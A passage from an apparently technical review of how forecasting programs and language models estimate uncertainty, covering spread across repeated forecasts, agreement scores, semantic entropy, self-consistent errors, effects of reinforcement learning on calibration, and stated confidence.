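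Zhu and Griffiths explain it with a model from psychology called the Bayesian Sampler. To judge an event with underlying probability *θ*, the forecaster imagines *N* cases, and the event happens in *x* of them. The forecaster then combines this count with a prior belief of strength *β* centered on 0.5, and answers (*x* + *β*)/(*N* + 2*β*). Over many repetitions, the answers have

mean = (*Nθ* + *β*)/(*N* + 2*β*)

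variance = *Nθ*(1 − *θ*)/(*N* + 2*β*)²

With *N* = 10 and *β* = 1, an underlying probability of 0.50 gives answers that average 0.50 with a spread of 0.13. An underlying probability of 0.05 gives answers that average 0.125 with a spread of 0.06.

If *N* and *β* are the same for every question, the mean determines the variance exactly, so measuring the spread is redundant. Spread could add information only if *N* varied, for example if a model in effect drew fewer samples on questions where it had less evidence. Zhu and Griffiths did not test this. They acknowledge that a rival account, in which noise corrupts the samples, fits their data about equally well. Their models replied with only a number, without searching or reasoning first, so the curve may differ for a model in a modern scaffold.

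The inverted U alone can make spread look informative, as with the sepsis vaccine and the close election. If 100 questions have a mean forecast of 0.05 and a spread of 0.02, and another 100 have a mean forecast of 0.50 and a spread of 0.10, the expected error is more than five times as high in the second group as in the first, even with perfect calibration.

### Why one outcome cannot show the width

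One could still hope that the spread measures how unsure the program is about the event's probability, whether or not that affects the score. The difficulty is checking it. Let *f*(*p*) be a distribution over the event's probability. The chance of a yes is the average of *p* under that distribution:

P(yes) = ∫ *p f*(*p*) d*p*

The probability of a yes is the mean of the distribution. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) have standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.20, but both give a yes a probability of 0.6. If each question resolves only once, a million outcomes would fit both distributions equally well.

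A single outcome can also mislead about the mean. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of a die. The right probability for a six is 1/6, but when a six comes up, a forecast of 1 scores better. This kind of luck averages out over many rolls, but the ambiguity about width remains because single outcomes can't distinguish a wide distribution from a narrow one.

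The same problem prevents a scoring rule from rewarding forecasters for reporting their spread honestly. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) looked for a rule that would be proper for a whole distribution, as the Brier score is for a single probability, and concluded that no meaningful one seems to exist. For a yes-or-no event, a forecaster who believes Beta(30, 20) and one who believes Beta(3, 2) both give yes a probability of 0.6. They therefore expect the same score for any distribution they might report, so the same report is best for both.

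Dai and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 30,000 artificial questions, each with a single outcome. Some were confident questions, with probabilities drawn from Beta(50, 10), which has a mean of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.05. For these, a small network trained on the outcomes alone returned Beta(1.4, 0.4). Its mean of 0.78 was close, but its standard deviation of 0.25 was five times the true value. When they added 1,000 simulated human forecasts per question, the network nearly recovered the true distribution, returning Beta(44.8, 9.1). However, they had drawn those forecasts from the true distribution. Real forecasters read the same news and may share its mistakes, so the spread of their forecasts may not match the true spread.

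Scores do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty either. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a calibrated test that gives a group of patients a 60% risk of cancer. Half the group could have a true risk of 100% and the other half 20%. The expected score of 0.24 would then consist of 0.16 from failing to tell the patients apart and 0.08 from chance. If every patient really had a 60% risk, all 0.24 would come from chance. A better test could improve the score only in the mixed group. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the avoidable part the grouping loss.

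The width can be detected when each case has two outcomes. If two patients drawn from the same part of the mixed group tend to have the same result, the test is missing something. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) develops this idea for data with several labels per case, such as an X-ray labeled twice. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) shows the converse for training, that a model that learns from one outcome per case can estimate the total uncertainty but cannot split it into its parts. Most forecasting questions have only one outcome, as with the WorldAtlas question about July 1, 2025.

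### What the width is good for

A distribution over probabilities still helps a forecaster who will see related events. Suppose a new judge will rule on a series of similar motions, and two forecasters both give a 60% chance that the judge grants the first. One has a Beta(30, 20) distribution, perhaps after studying many comparable judges, and the other has a Beta(3, 2) distribution.

| | Beta(30, 20) | Beta(3, 2) |
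|---|---|---|
| Judge grants the first motion | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Judge grants the second, after granting the first | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Judge grants the sixth, after granting five | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Judge grants both of the first two | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The wider distribution moves further with each ruling. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) uses this to measure spread. It trains a model on pairs of outcomes for the same case, showing it one outcome before it predicts the other. If the model's first forecast already equals the true probability, seeing an outcome doesn't improve the second. For a calibrated model, the variance of the true probability is the first forecast times the rise in the second forecast after a yes. For Beta(3, 2), that is 0.6 × (0.667 − 0.6) = 0.04, and its square root is the standard deviation, 0.20.

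The formula also gives a way to test whether the spread across repeated runs reflects uncertainty about the probability. If it does, a yes on one event should raise the forecast for the next similar event from 0.60 to about 0.73 for the wide set, but leave it at about 0.60 for the narrow set. If a program's forecasts moved by the same amount in both cases, its spread would be measuring something else.

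Valuing a bet that depends on several events also requires knowing the spread. In *From Predictions to Decisions*, Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) compare two beliefs about a coin. One is that it lands heads two-thirds of the time. The other is that there is a 2/3 chance it has two heads and a 1/3 chance it has two tails. Both give the next toss a 1/3 chance of tails. But the chance of three tails in a row is 1/27 under the first belief and 1/3 under the second, so the value of a bet on all three tosses can differ greatly between them.

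Their other example is a service that recommends two films and wants the customer to like at least one. The customer is one of two types, but the service doesn't know which. Two films each have a 62% chance of pleasing an unknown customer. Two others have only a 50% chance each, but one is almost certain to please the first type and the other the second. Picking the two films with the highest individual chances leaves a risk of more than 10% that the customer likes neither, while picking the 50% films almost removes that risk.

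For a single bet on a single event, none of this matters. The expected payoff depends only on the mean.

### The test a study must pass

A study that claims spread carries information about events should compare questions with equal mean forecasts and check whether *q* differs between narrow and wide spreads. This needs only one outcome per question. It is a special case of Perez-Lebel and colleagues' method for detecting grouping loss, which splits cases with equal forecasts into subgroups and compares how often the event happens in each. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies this method to language models' confidence in their answers. Simply plotting Brier score against variance, as Dai and colleagues do, does not rule out the inverted U as an explanation.

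The groups have to be narrow because, in a group containing every mean from 0.05 to 0.25, the expected score still varies from 0.05 to 0.19, and the spread may vary with it. Regression does not need groups. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) estimates *q* as a smooth function of the mean and the variance by fitting a curve to the outcomes. The method uses a second outcome per case only to check whether the variance is the right size.

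The analysis must also allow the effect to change direction. If scattered runs indicate overconfidence, events with a mean of 0.80 will happen less than 80% of the time, and events with a mean of 0.20 will happen more than 20% of the time. If the analysis looks for a shift in the same direction everywhere, these opposite shifts could cancel out. One remedy is to reword every question with a mean below 0.5 as its opposite, so that a forecast of 0.20 for yes becomes 0.80 for no.

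This takes a lot of questions. Suppose that when the mean estimate is 0.60, the event happens 60% of the time if the spread is narrow and 50% if it is wide. A study would need nearly 400 questions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The spring 2025 Metaculus set has 113 questions across all levels of the mean. Finding no effect in a small study is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

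The study should then compare the program's error with that of a simple baseline on the same questions. In the invented group where forecasts of 0.80 came true 60% of the time, a wide spread would identify forecasts that are worse than none, because their expected score was 0.28 and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The base rate can be a harder standard to beat. In Dai and colleagues' test set, 83% of the questions resolved no, so someone who knew that rate and always answered 17% would have scored 0.141. Claude Sonnet 4's stated probabilities scored slightly worse, at 0.146.

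A baseline that varies by question, such as a market price or a cheap model without search, can also show whether the spread predicts errors particular to the program or errors that both make. Suppose the program's score is 0.16 on questions with a narrow spread and a worse 0.28 on those with a wide one, while the cheap model scores 0.18 and 0.30. The questions with a wide spread are then harder for both, and switching to the cheap model when the program's runs disagree would make the forecasts worse.

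## Agreement among repeated answers as a measure of confidence

Most research on repeated sampling uses questions with known answers, such as trivia, arithmetic and reading comprehension. Researchers can score a model's responses without waiting for an event to resolve, so there is much more evidence on these questions than on forecasts.

### The agreement score and semantic entropy

Suppose a model answers "Which planet has the most known moons?" ten times, giving Saturn six times, Jupiter three times and Uranus once. The agreement score is the share of answers that match the most common one, here 0.6.

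Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the share of matching answers that unlimited sampling would produce. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, uses a standard bound under which the two differ by at most √(ln 40/(2*k*)) with 95% probability, where *k* is the number of samples. The bound is 0.43 for ten samples and 0.78 for three, so it rules out almost no values. An exact binomial calculation gives a narrower range, from 0.26 to 0.88 for six matches out of ten. More samples narrow the range further but require more computation, so some researchers train models to output their agreement score after a single run.

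The agreement score ignores how the other four answers divide. Semantic entropy takes this into account:

1. Sample several answers at a temperature above zero.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second model judges whether each answer implies the other, and two answers belong together if the implication holds in both directions.
3. Calculate each group's share of the samples, *p<sub>g</sub>*.
4. Compute the entropy, *H* = −Σ *p<sub>g</sub>* ln *p<sub>g</sub>*.

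The entropy *H* is 0.90 for the shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It would be zero if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. If the four answers other than Saturn had been four different planets, the agreement score would still be 0.6, but the entropy would rise to 1.23.

The grouping matters because models can word the same answer in different ways. If three of the six answers are "Saturn", two are "It's Saturn" and one is "The planet Saturn", counting these as three different answers would raise the entropy from 0.90 to 1.50.

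Xuezhi Wang and colleagues showed in 2022 that a majority vote over sampled chains of reasoning makes answers more accurate. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues used it in *Nature* in 2024 to detect false answers. These researchers tested models far weaker than current ones, so their accuracy figures are now mostly of historical interest.

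### The consistency hypothesis

All these methods assume that answers which recur are more likely to be right. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turn this assumption into three statements that a statistical test can check:

- **Sim-Correct:** a correct answer is more similar to the other correct answers than an incorrect answer is.
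- **Sim-Separate:** correct answers are more similar to each other than incorrect answers are to each other.
- **Sim-Any:** a correct answer is more similar to all the other answers, right or wrong, than an incorrect answer is.

Each statement holds if one average similarity, *μ<sub>C</sub>* for correct answers, exceeds another, *μ<sub>I</sub>* for incorrect ones. In the moon example, suppose two answers have a similarity of 1 if they name the same planet and 0 otherwise. Saturn is correct, and each Saturn answer matches five of the other nine, an average similarity of 0.56. The four wrong answers average 0.17, so Sim-Any holds. If six answers had named Jupiter and three Saturn, the correct answers would average 0.22 and the wrong ones 0.48, so Sim-Any would fail.

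The other two statements hold in both cases because correct answers to this question always match each other. Those statements also require knowing which answers are correct, so only Sim-Any can help someone who doesn't know.

Xiao and colleagues tested the statements on eight datasets covering question answering, summarization and translating questions into database queries. They sampled 30 answers per question, five at each of six temperatures, and mostly measured similarity by word overlap. On average, all three statements held on every dataset, and the difference was largest for Sim-Correct.

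Support was weaker for individual questions. On a dataset of real search queries, Xiao and colleagues had to pool about five questions at a time before 60% of the groups passed the test for Sim-Any. Small samples partly explain this. On two of the three query datasets, support for the hypothesis was also weaker for a model fine-tuned to write database queries than for a more general one. The researchers suggest that wrong answers may vary less after fine-tuning, but the two models also differed in other ways.

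When used as a measure of confidence, an answer's average similarity to the other sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.85 on questions about conversations, 0.80 on trivia and 0.76 on database queries. The average probability of the answer's tokens had AUROCs of 0.75, 0.74 and 0.62 on the same tasks.

A good AUROC requires only that correct answers tend to have higher agreement than incorrect ones. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied calibration, a stricter condition that requires the agreement score to match accuracy.

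They expect this of base models, which have only learned to predict the next token of existing text. Suppose that when a base model's most common answer made up 70% of its repeated answers, it was right only 60% of the time. Making that answer slightly less likely would improve the model's predictions, and training should produce such an easy improvement. But the model has to adjust from its first token onward, so it must be able to predict from the question alone which answers it is likely to give.

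Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, taking 50 samples per question. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones did about as well as large ones. The models were poorly calibrated on mathematics problems when they reasoned first. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right but made up well below 100% of the samples, so agreement understated the models' accuracy.

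### Agreement against other measures

In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) compared four measures on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. On 500 trivia questions, the average similarity between five sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for the model's stated confidence and 0.84 for the probability of the answer's tokens. The order was the same on 310 reading questions, with 0.76 for similarity and 0.84 for token probability. Multiplying an uncertainty score based on token probability by one based on disagreement between the samples gave 0.84 on both sets of questions, so the extra samples added almost nothing to token probability alone.

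The average similarity was also too low to read as a probability of being right. It was 38% on the trivia questions, but the model got 51% of them right. Part of the gap probably comes from averaging over pairs. In the moon example, only 18 of the 45 pairs of answers (40%) match, although the agreement score is 60%.

*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that agreement did better than token probabilities, the reverse of what Hobelsberger and colleagues found. With Llama 3 8B on school mathematics, agreement had an AUROC of 0.89 and token probabilities had 0.69. On search queries the figures were 0.75 and 0.52. Response length may explain the difference between the studies. Nan and colleagues sampled full chains of reasoning, where most token probabilities concern wording rather than the answer, while Hobelsberger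 and colleagues asked for short answers.

*When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, sampling five answers to each of 130 prompts from each of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. All five answers agreed in 421 of the 520 prompt-model pairs, and the shared answer was wrong in 9.5% of those. In the other 99 pairs, the majority answer was wrong 61.6% of the time. Semantic entropy did no better than plain entropy over the final answers, since grouping by meaning changes little when answers are numbers or letters.

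The large gap in error rates partly reflects how the study pools its tasks. The AUROC was 0.68 for mathematics and 0.66 for multiple-choice questions, but 0.96 for 30 prompts that imposed a rule, such as writing a sentence without digits. For those prompts, the researchers compared samples only by whether each one obeyed the rule. Anyone who can check that already knows which responses are wrong, so agreement among the samples has no practical value there as a warning of error.

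### Agents that take different paths

Mehta's study of agents is closer to forecasting scaffolds, which search and reason in several steps. Four models answered 200 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different documents. Each agent could search ten paragraphs, retrieve one or give a final answer. Mehta ran every model ten times on every question, 8,000 runs in all, and counted how many different sequences of actions each model took on each question.

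| Model | Accuracy, at most 2 paths | Accuracy, 4 or more paths | Gap in points | Gap on easy questions | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 45.3 | 16.5 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 32.8 | 6.8 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 26.1 | −0.5 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 17.6 | 11.2 | 0.71 |

The AUROC column is somewhat flattering, because Mehta reports whichever measure of consistency worked best for each model on these same questions.

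Difficulty explains much of the gap. Mehta rated each question by the average accuracy of all four models and called 132 of the 200 easy. Among these, the gap shrank for every model and vanished for Claude. After controlling for difficulty across all questions, the correlation between the number of paths and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. Mehta attributes Claude's result to a ceiling effect, since it was consistent and correct on 68% of questions. The control may also be too strict, because a model's own accuracy makes up a quarter of the difficulty rating. Even so, for three of the four models, most of the apparent link between path count and accuracy came from question difficulty.

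*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that ambiguous instructions made the details of agents' tool calls 28% less consistent, and traces 60% of agents' divergence to the first two steps. But in Mehta's study, agreement after two steps was a poor predictor of whether the final answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.60. Agents can search in different orders and still find the same fact.

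Comparing final answers worked better. When Mehta accepted an answer only if three runs agreed, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 79.6% to 88.1%, but it answered only 55% of the questions. Those figures imply that a majority vote would have been right on about 70% of the questions it skipped. Claude and Llama also reached 87% to 88%, while Gemini gained just one point. Taking a majority vote of three instead of skipping questions added two points at most. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) explains that each step of an agent builds on its own earlier output, so one mistake can lead to a series of linked errors.

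Sampling settings can distort these comparisons. At a temperature of 0.7, Gemini at first repeated the same actions in more than 99% of runs. It varied as much as the other models only after Mehta changed a second sampling setting. Without that change, Gemini would have looked almost perfectly consistent while having the lowest accuracy of the four.

### What the disagreement is about

A vote of three to two gives an agreement score of 0.6 whether the minority made a careless mistake or found a decisive fact. Jiang (2026), in *DISCOUQ*, tested whether reading the arguments improves on counting votes. Five copies of the open model Qwen3.5-27B, each told to play a different role, such as devil's advocate or systematic verifier, answered 2,750 questions. The variation in their answers therefore reflects differences between prompts as well as differences between runs.

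When the five disagreed, the same model read their arguments and scored features of the dispute, including how much evidence the two sides shared, how strong the minority's case was, how certain the majority sounded, and whether the reasoning split early or late. A simple statistical model then combined these scores with the vote count to estimate the chance that the majority was right.

| Questions | Vote count alone | With features of the dispute |
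|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no reasoning) | 0.647 | 0.706 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.841 | 0.870 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.798 | 0.867 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.796 | 0.766 |
| Average AUROC | 0.770 | 0.802 |

The content of the disagreeing answers added information on three of the four question sets. On the fourth, ARC-Challenge, Jiang's method may have done worse because it had only 500 questions to learn from, since training on the other three sets raised its result there to 0.801. The comparison gives Jiang's method a slight advantage because it learns from questions with known answers, which counting votes doesn't require. On StrategyQA, the most useful feature was how certain the wording of the majority's answers was.

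A simpler method, asking the model to read all five responses and give its own answer and confidence, did almost as well as Jiang's features on average, with an AUROC of 0.791, and better on the most evenly divided questions. This suggests that a forecasting system should keep the reasoning behind each run as well as its probability.

### Errors that every sample repeats

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its agreement score is 1 and its entropy is zero, the same as for a correct answer that never varies. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They took one answer at temperature zero and 15 random samples, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning.

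When all the errors in a test set were self-consistent, meaning the model repeated the same wrong answer across samples, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and two datasets. For errors that varied between samples, it reached 0.82 to 0.92. The poor result follows almost directly from the definition of semantic entropy. Self-consistent errors have the lowest possible entropy, while some correct answers vary a little, so the errors can even look more trustworthy than those correct answers.

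Tan and colleagues compared nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models gave varying wrong answers to the same question far less often than smaller ones, but they repeated the same wrong answer about as often, or slightly more often. Checking whether repeated answers agree therefore detects a smaller share of the errors that larger models make.

The newer studies also found that models can consistently repeat wrong answers. In Arana and colleagues' data, 40 of the 101 errors were unanimous. In Mehta's, 61% of Claude's errors came on questions where it took at most two paths, compared with 25% of Llama's. About 30% of the consistent errors on hard questions were correct answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul", but the rest were real mistakes. A second model can expose some consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently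 repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors, though models do share some mistakes.

### How training changes agreement

Reinforcement learning may make agreement less informative. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward is often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose that on some type of question a model's favored answer is right 60% of the time and its second choice 40%. If the model gives the two answers in those proportions, it is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, but if it always gives the favored answer, it is right 60% of the time. A reward for correct answers therefore pushes the agreement score towards 1, while accuracy rises only to 60%. Training on existing text does not have this effect, because the best way to predict text is to match the proportions. *Calibration as a First-Class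 Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks also encourage confident guessing, because they score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's outputs became steadily less varied during reinforcement learning. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that in some models the final answers converged even as token choices became more random, so varied reasoning does not guarantee varied conclusions.

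Some of the lost variety was useful. Training raised the share of leg-counting puzzles that a model solved in one attempt from 4% to 28%. But with 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, the model solved 40% at least once before training and only 30% afterward. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes such losses to continued training on questions the model can already solve, which narrows its range of answers without extending what it can do.

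The effect is more extreme when developers have no answer key and reward a model for matching its own majority answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of the most common answer then approaches 1, whether or not it is right. Agreement therefore no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found in experiments that this happened sooner with 16 or more samples per question.

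With ordinary rewards, the evidence is clearest for calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a third version, trained further on preferences between pairs of answers, was much worse. Many other models trained this way were also overconfident, with agreement scores well above their accuracy.

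Agreement can still be useful for ranking answers when a model is overconfident. If training raises agreement from 0.5 to 0.8 on hard questions and from 0.7 to 0.95 on easy ones, the order stays the same, and so does the AUROC. Two studies have compared rankings before and after reinforcement learning, but both used measures of confidence other than agreement. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found almost no change, with an AUROC of 0.806 before and 0.809 after.

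Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, used token probabilities to measure the confidence of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. Before the trained model started reasoning, it was more confident on problems it went on to fail, with an average AUROC of 0.32. Its confidence after reasoning was useful for choosing which solutions to count in a vote. A vote among the most confident 10% of its solutions was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a vote among all of them.

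Mehta tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro after they had undergone reinforcement learning, and the consistency of their answers still predicted errors better than chance. The developers have not released the base models, so it is unknown how much better consistency would have predicted errors before that training.

### From answers to forecasts

When a model's answers to a factual question disagree, the causes are in principle removable. Nan and colleagues distinguish two of them, ambiguity in the question and a gap in the model's knowledge. As an example of ambiguity, a model asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920 sometimes named Robert Borden and sometimes Arthur Meighen, who both held the office that year. The model showed a gap in knowledge on a question about a flashlight, where its answers split evenly over whether a battery stores chemical or electrical energy.

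Nan and colleagues used a second model to judge whether ten answers to each question disagreed because the question was ambiguous or because the first model lacked knowledge. When they then clarified the wording of the questions, disagreement fell sharply where the second model had attributed it to ambiguity and persisted where it had attributed it to missing knowledge. In forecasts, chance is a third cause of disagreement, and neither clearer wording nor more knowledge can remove it.

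When a question has one right answer, disagreement among the sampled answers means that some are wrong. With an agreement score of 0.6, no answer accounts for more than 60% of the samples, so at least 40% of them are wrong. A perfect answerer must therefore give the same answer every time. A perfect forecaster also gives the same estimate every time, but its expected error can still be large, as when it returns 0.50 in every run for a fair coin toss.

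Counting matching answers makes little sense for probabilities. Forecasts of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32 have an agreement score of only 1/3, although their standard deviation is under one percentage point. Counting works better with yes-or-no answers, but the share of yes answers is then itself a probability forecast. If seven of ten runs answer yes, the forecast is 0.7, and the standard deviation of the answers, √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.46, adds no information because it is determined by that share. Even the share may be misleading after reinforcement learning. A model rewarded for each correct answer does best by answering yes in all ten runs, whether the chance of the event is 60% or 95%.

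## Confidence a model states in words or numbers

Computing an agreement score from ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. Asking the model how sure it is takes less, and works even with commercial models that do not provide their token probabilities. But researchers use "confidence" to describe requests for different things.

### Three things a model can state

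To get a forecast from a model, researchers ask it for the probability of an event. Dai and colleagues, for example, used the instruction "Make a prediction of the probability that the question will be resolved as true" and required a number between 0 and 1.

For factual questions, researchers instead ask the model for the probability that its own answer is right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) repeats the model's earlier answer in the prompt and asks "how likely the answer above is to be correct", with ten choices from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1).

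A model can also state its confidence in a probability it has given. In another prompt, Dai and colleagues ask for a forecast and then add "report how confident you are in that probability", where 0 means no confidence and 1 means extremely confident.

The table shows what a sensible forecaster might state in three invented cases.

| Question | Probability of yes | Probability that its answer is right | Confidence in the probability |
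|---|---|---|---|
| Will a fair coin land heads? | 0.5 | 0.5 | Near 1 |
| Will a bill pass, if the forecaster knows nothing about it? | 0.5 | 0.5 | Near 0 |
| Will a bill pass, if a careful count finds few supporters? | 0.1 | 0.9, answering no | High |

For a yes-or-no event, the probability of yes also gives the probability of being right, since a 10% chance of yes means a 90% chance that "no" is correct. Confidence in that probability is a separate quantity that corresponds to the width of a distribution. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2), for example, both have a mean of 0.6, but the second is wider. Nobody can determine this width from a single outcome. The prompt also doesn't define what a confidence of 0.7 means, so nobody can check its calibration. In Dai and colleagues' tests, stated confidence was a noisy predictor of forecast error.

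### Overconfidence and round numbers

Models mostly give high, round numbers when asked how confident they are in their answers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models 3,136 questions on academic subjects, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence.

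| Model | Most common value | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42% of answers) | 81% | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (36%) | 76% | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51%) | 79% | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (39%) | 72% | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68%) | 78% | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (56%) | 68% | 0.17 | 0.74 |

GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the questions where it stated a confidence of 95. Gemini was right on 79% of those where it stated 100, hardly more than its overall accuracy. If all of Gemini's answers came from one pool, its AUROC could be at most about 0.57 given those figures. Dai and Wang report averages over three datasets, so either Gemini's confidence behaved very differently across datasets or the figures contain an error.

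The larger model did better in both the Llama and Qwen pairs, but Gemini, a frontier model, ranked below Llama 4 Scout. Every model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better, relative to the model's accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. When Dai and Wang changed the scale to run from 60 to 100, the models' confidence ratings still clustered near the top.

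Very small models can be much worse. In Cacioli's *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), six of seven models stated at least 95% confidence on over 87% of questions. Two never stated low confidence in more than 500 attempts. Hobelsberger and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 3B stated an average confidence of 98.8% on school mathematics but got 65% right. Its AUROC was 0.55, so its stated confidence was almost useless for finding errors.

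Event probabilities are overconfident too, though less severely. On Dai and colleagues' 1,614 test questions, the calibration error was 0.10 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.16 for Qwen3-8B. Larger models were not always better calibrated, as Qwen2.5-72B had a larger error than the 7-billion-parameter version. Averaging three of Claude's forecasts barely reduced its error, because the average of forecasts that are all too extreme is also too extreme. A standard correction fitted to earlier outcomes cut the error from 0.104 to 0.034. The correction moves every forecast of 0.9 to the same new value, so it improves calibration but not the ranking of events.

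### Does stated confidence reflect the model's own variability?

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested fairly directly whether a model's judgments of its own accuracy reflect the variability of its answers. They sampled ten answers to each question, paired questions that had different levels of agreement among their answers, and asked GPT-4.1-mini which question in each pair it was more likely to answer correctly. It chose the question with more agreement 57% of the time on academic questions, 61% on mathematics and 68% on trivia. Guessing would give 50%, so the model's judgments reflected its variability only weakly.

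Confidence expressed in words, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure", requires a different test. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), a second model compares each sentence with other sampled responses. It scores each response 0 if it is consistent with the sentence, 1 if it is not, and 0.5 if the comparison does not apply. If hedging reflects variability, sentences with higher scores should contain more hedging. In 2024, Yona and colleagues found that hedging did not vary with the consistency of the responses, whatever the prompt.

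In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared how well confidence stated in words, confidence stated in numbers, and sampling predict whether an answer is correct. They paid people to rate the confidence of hedged sentences from 0 to 100, then trained a small model to predict the ratings. The table gives AUROCs on three sets of factual questions. The last row for each model is for a sampling method based on how much the sampled answers differ in meaning.

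| Model and measure | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary wording | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to hedge when unsure | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini, stated number | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5-mini, sampling | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ordinary wording | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, told to hedge when unsure | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
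| GPT-OSS-120B, stated number | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, sampling | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Telling the models to hedge helped in every case, but stated numbers usually did better than words. Neither stated numbers nor sampling was consistently better than the other.

Other comparisons also disagree. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement among sampled answers had about twice the resolution of stated confidence across 30 combinations of open models and test conditions, meaning that it sorted answers into groups whose accuracy differed more. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), agreement with three extra samples was the weakest measure for a DeepSeek model and a Claude Sonnet model, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79. These results are imprecise because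 the two models made only nine and eight errors.

The number of samples probably explains part of the disagreement. Three extra samples allow only four possible agreement scores, so many right and wrong answers get the same score. The quality of stated confidence also matters, since almost any measure beats the stated confidence of a model that gives 95% nearly every time. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three reasoning models on 17 tasks and found that agreement did worse than stated confidence with moderate numbers of samples.

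### Combining stated confidence with agreement

Del and colleagues got the best results by combining the two measures. With two samples, the combination raised the AUROC by up to 12 points on average and beat either measure alone, even when that measure used many more samples. The gain was largest in mathematics.

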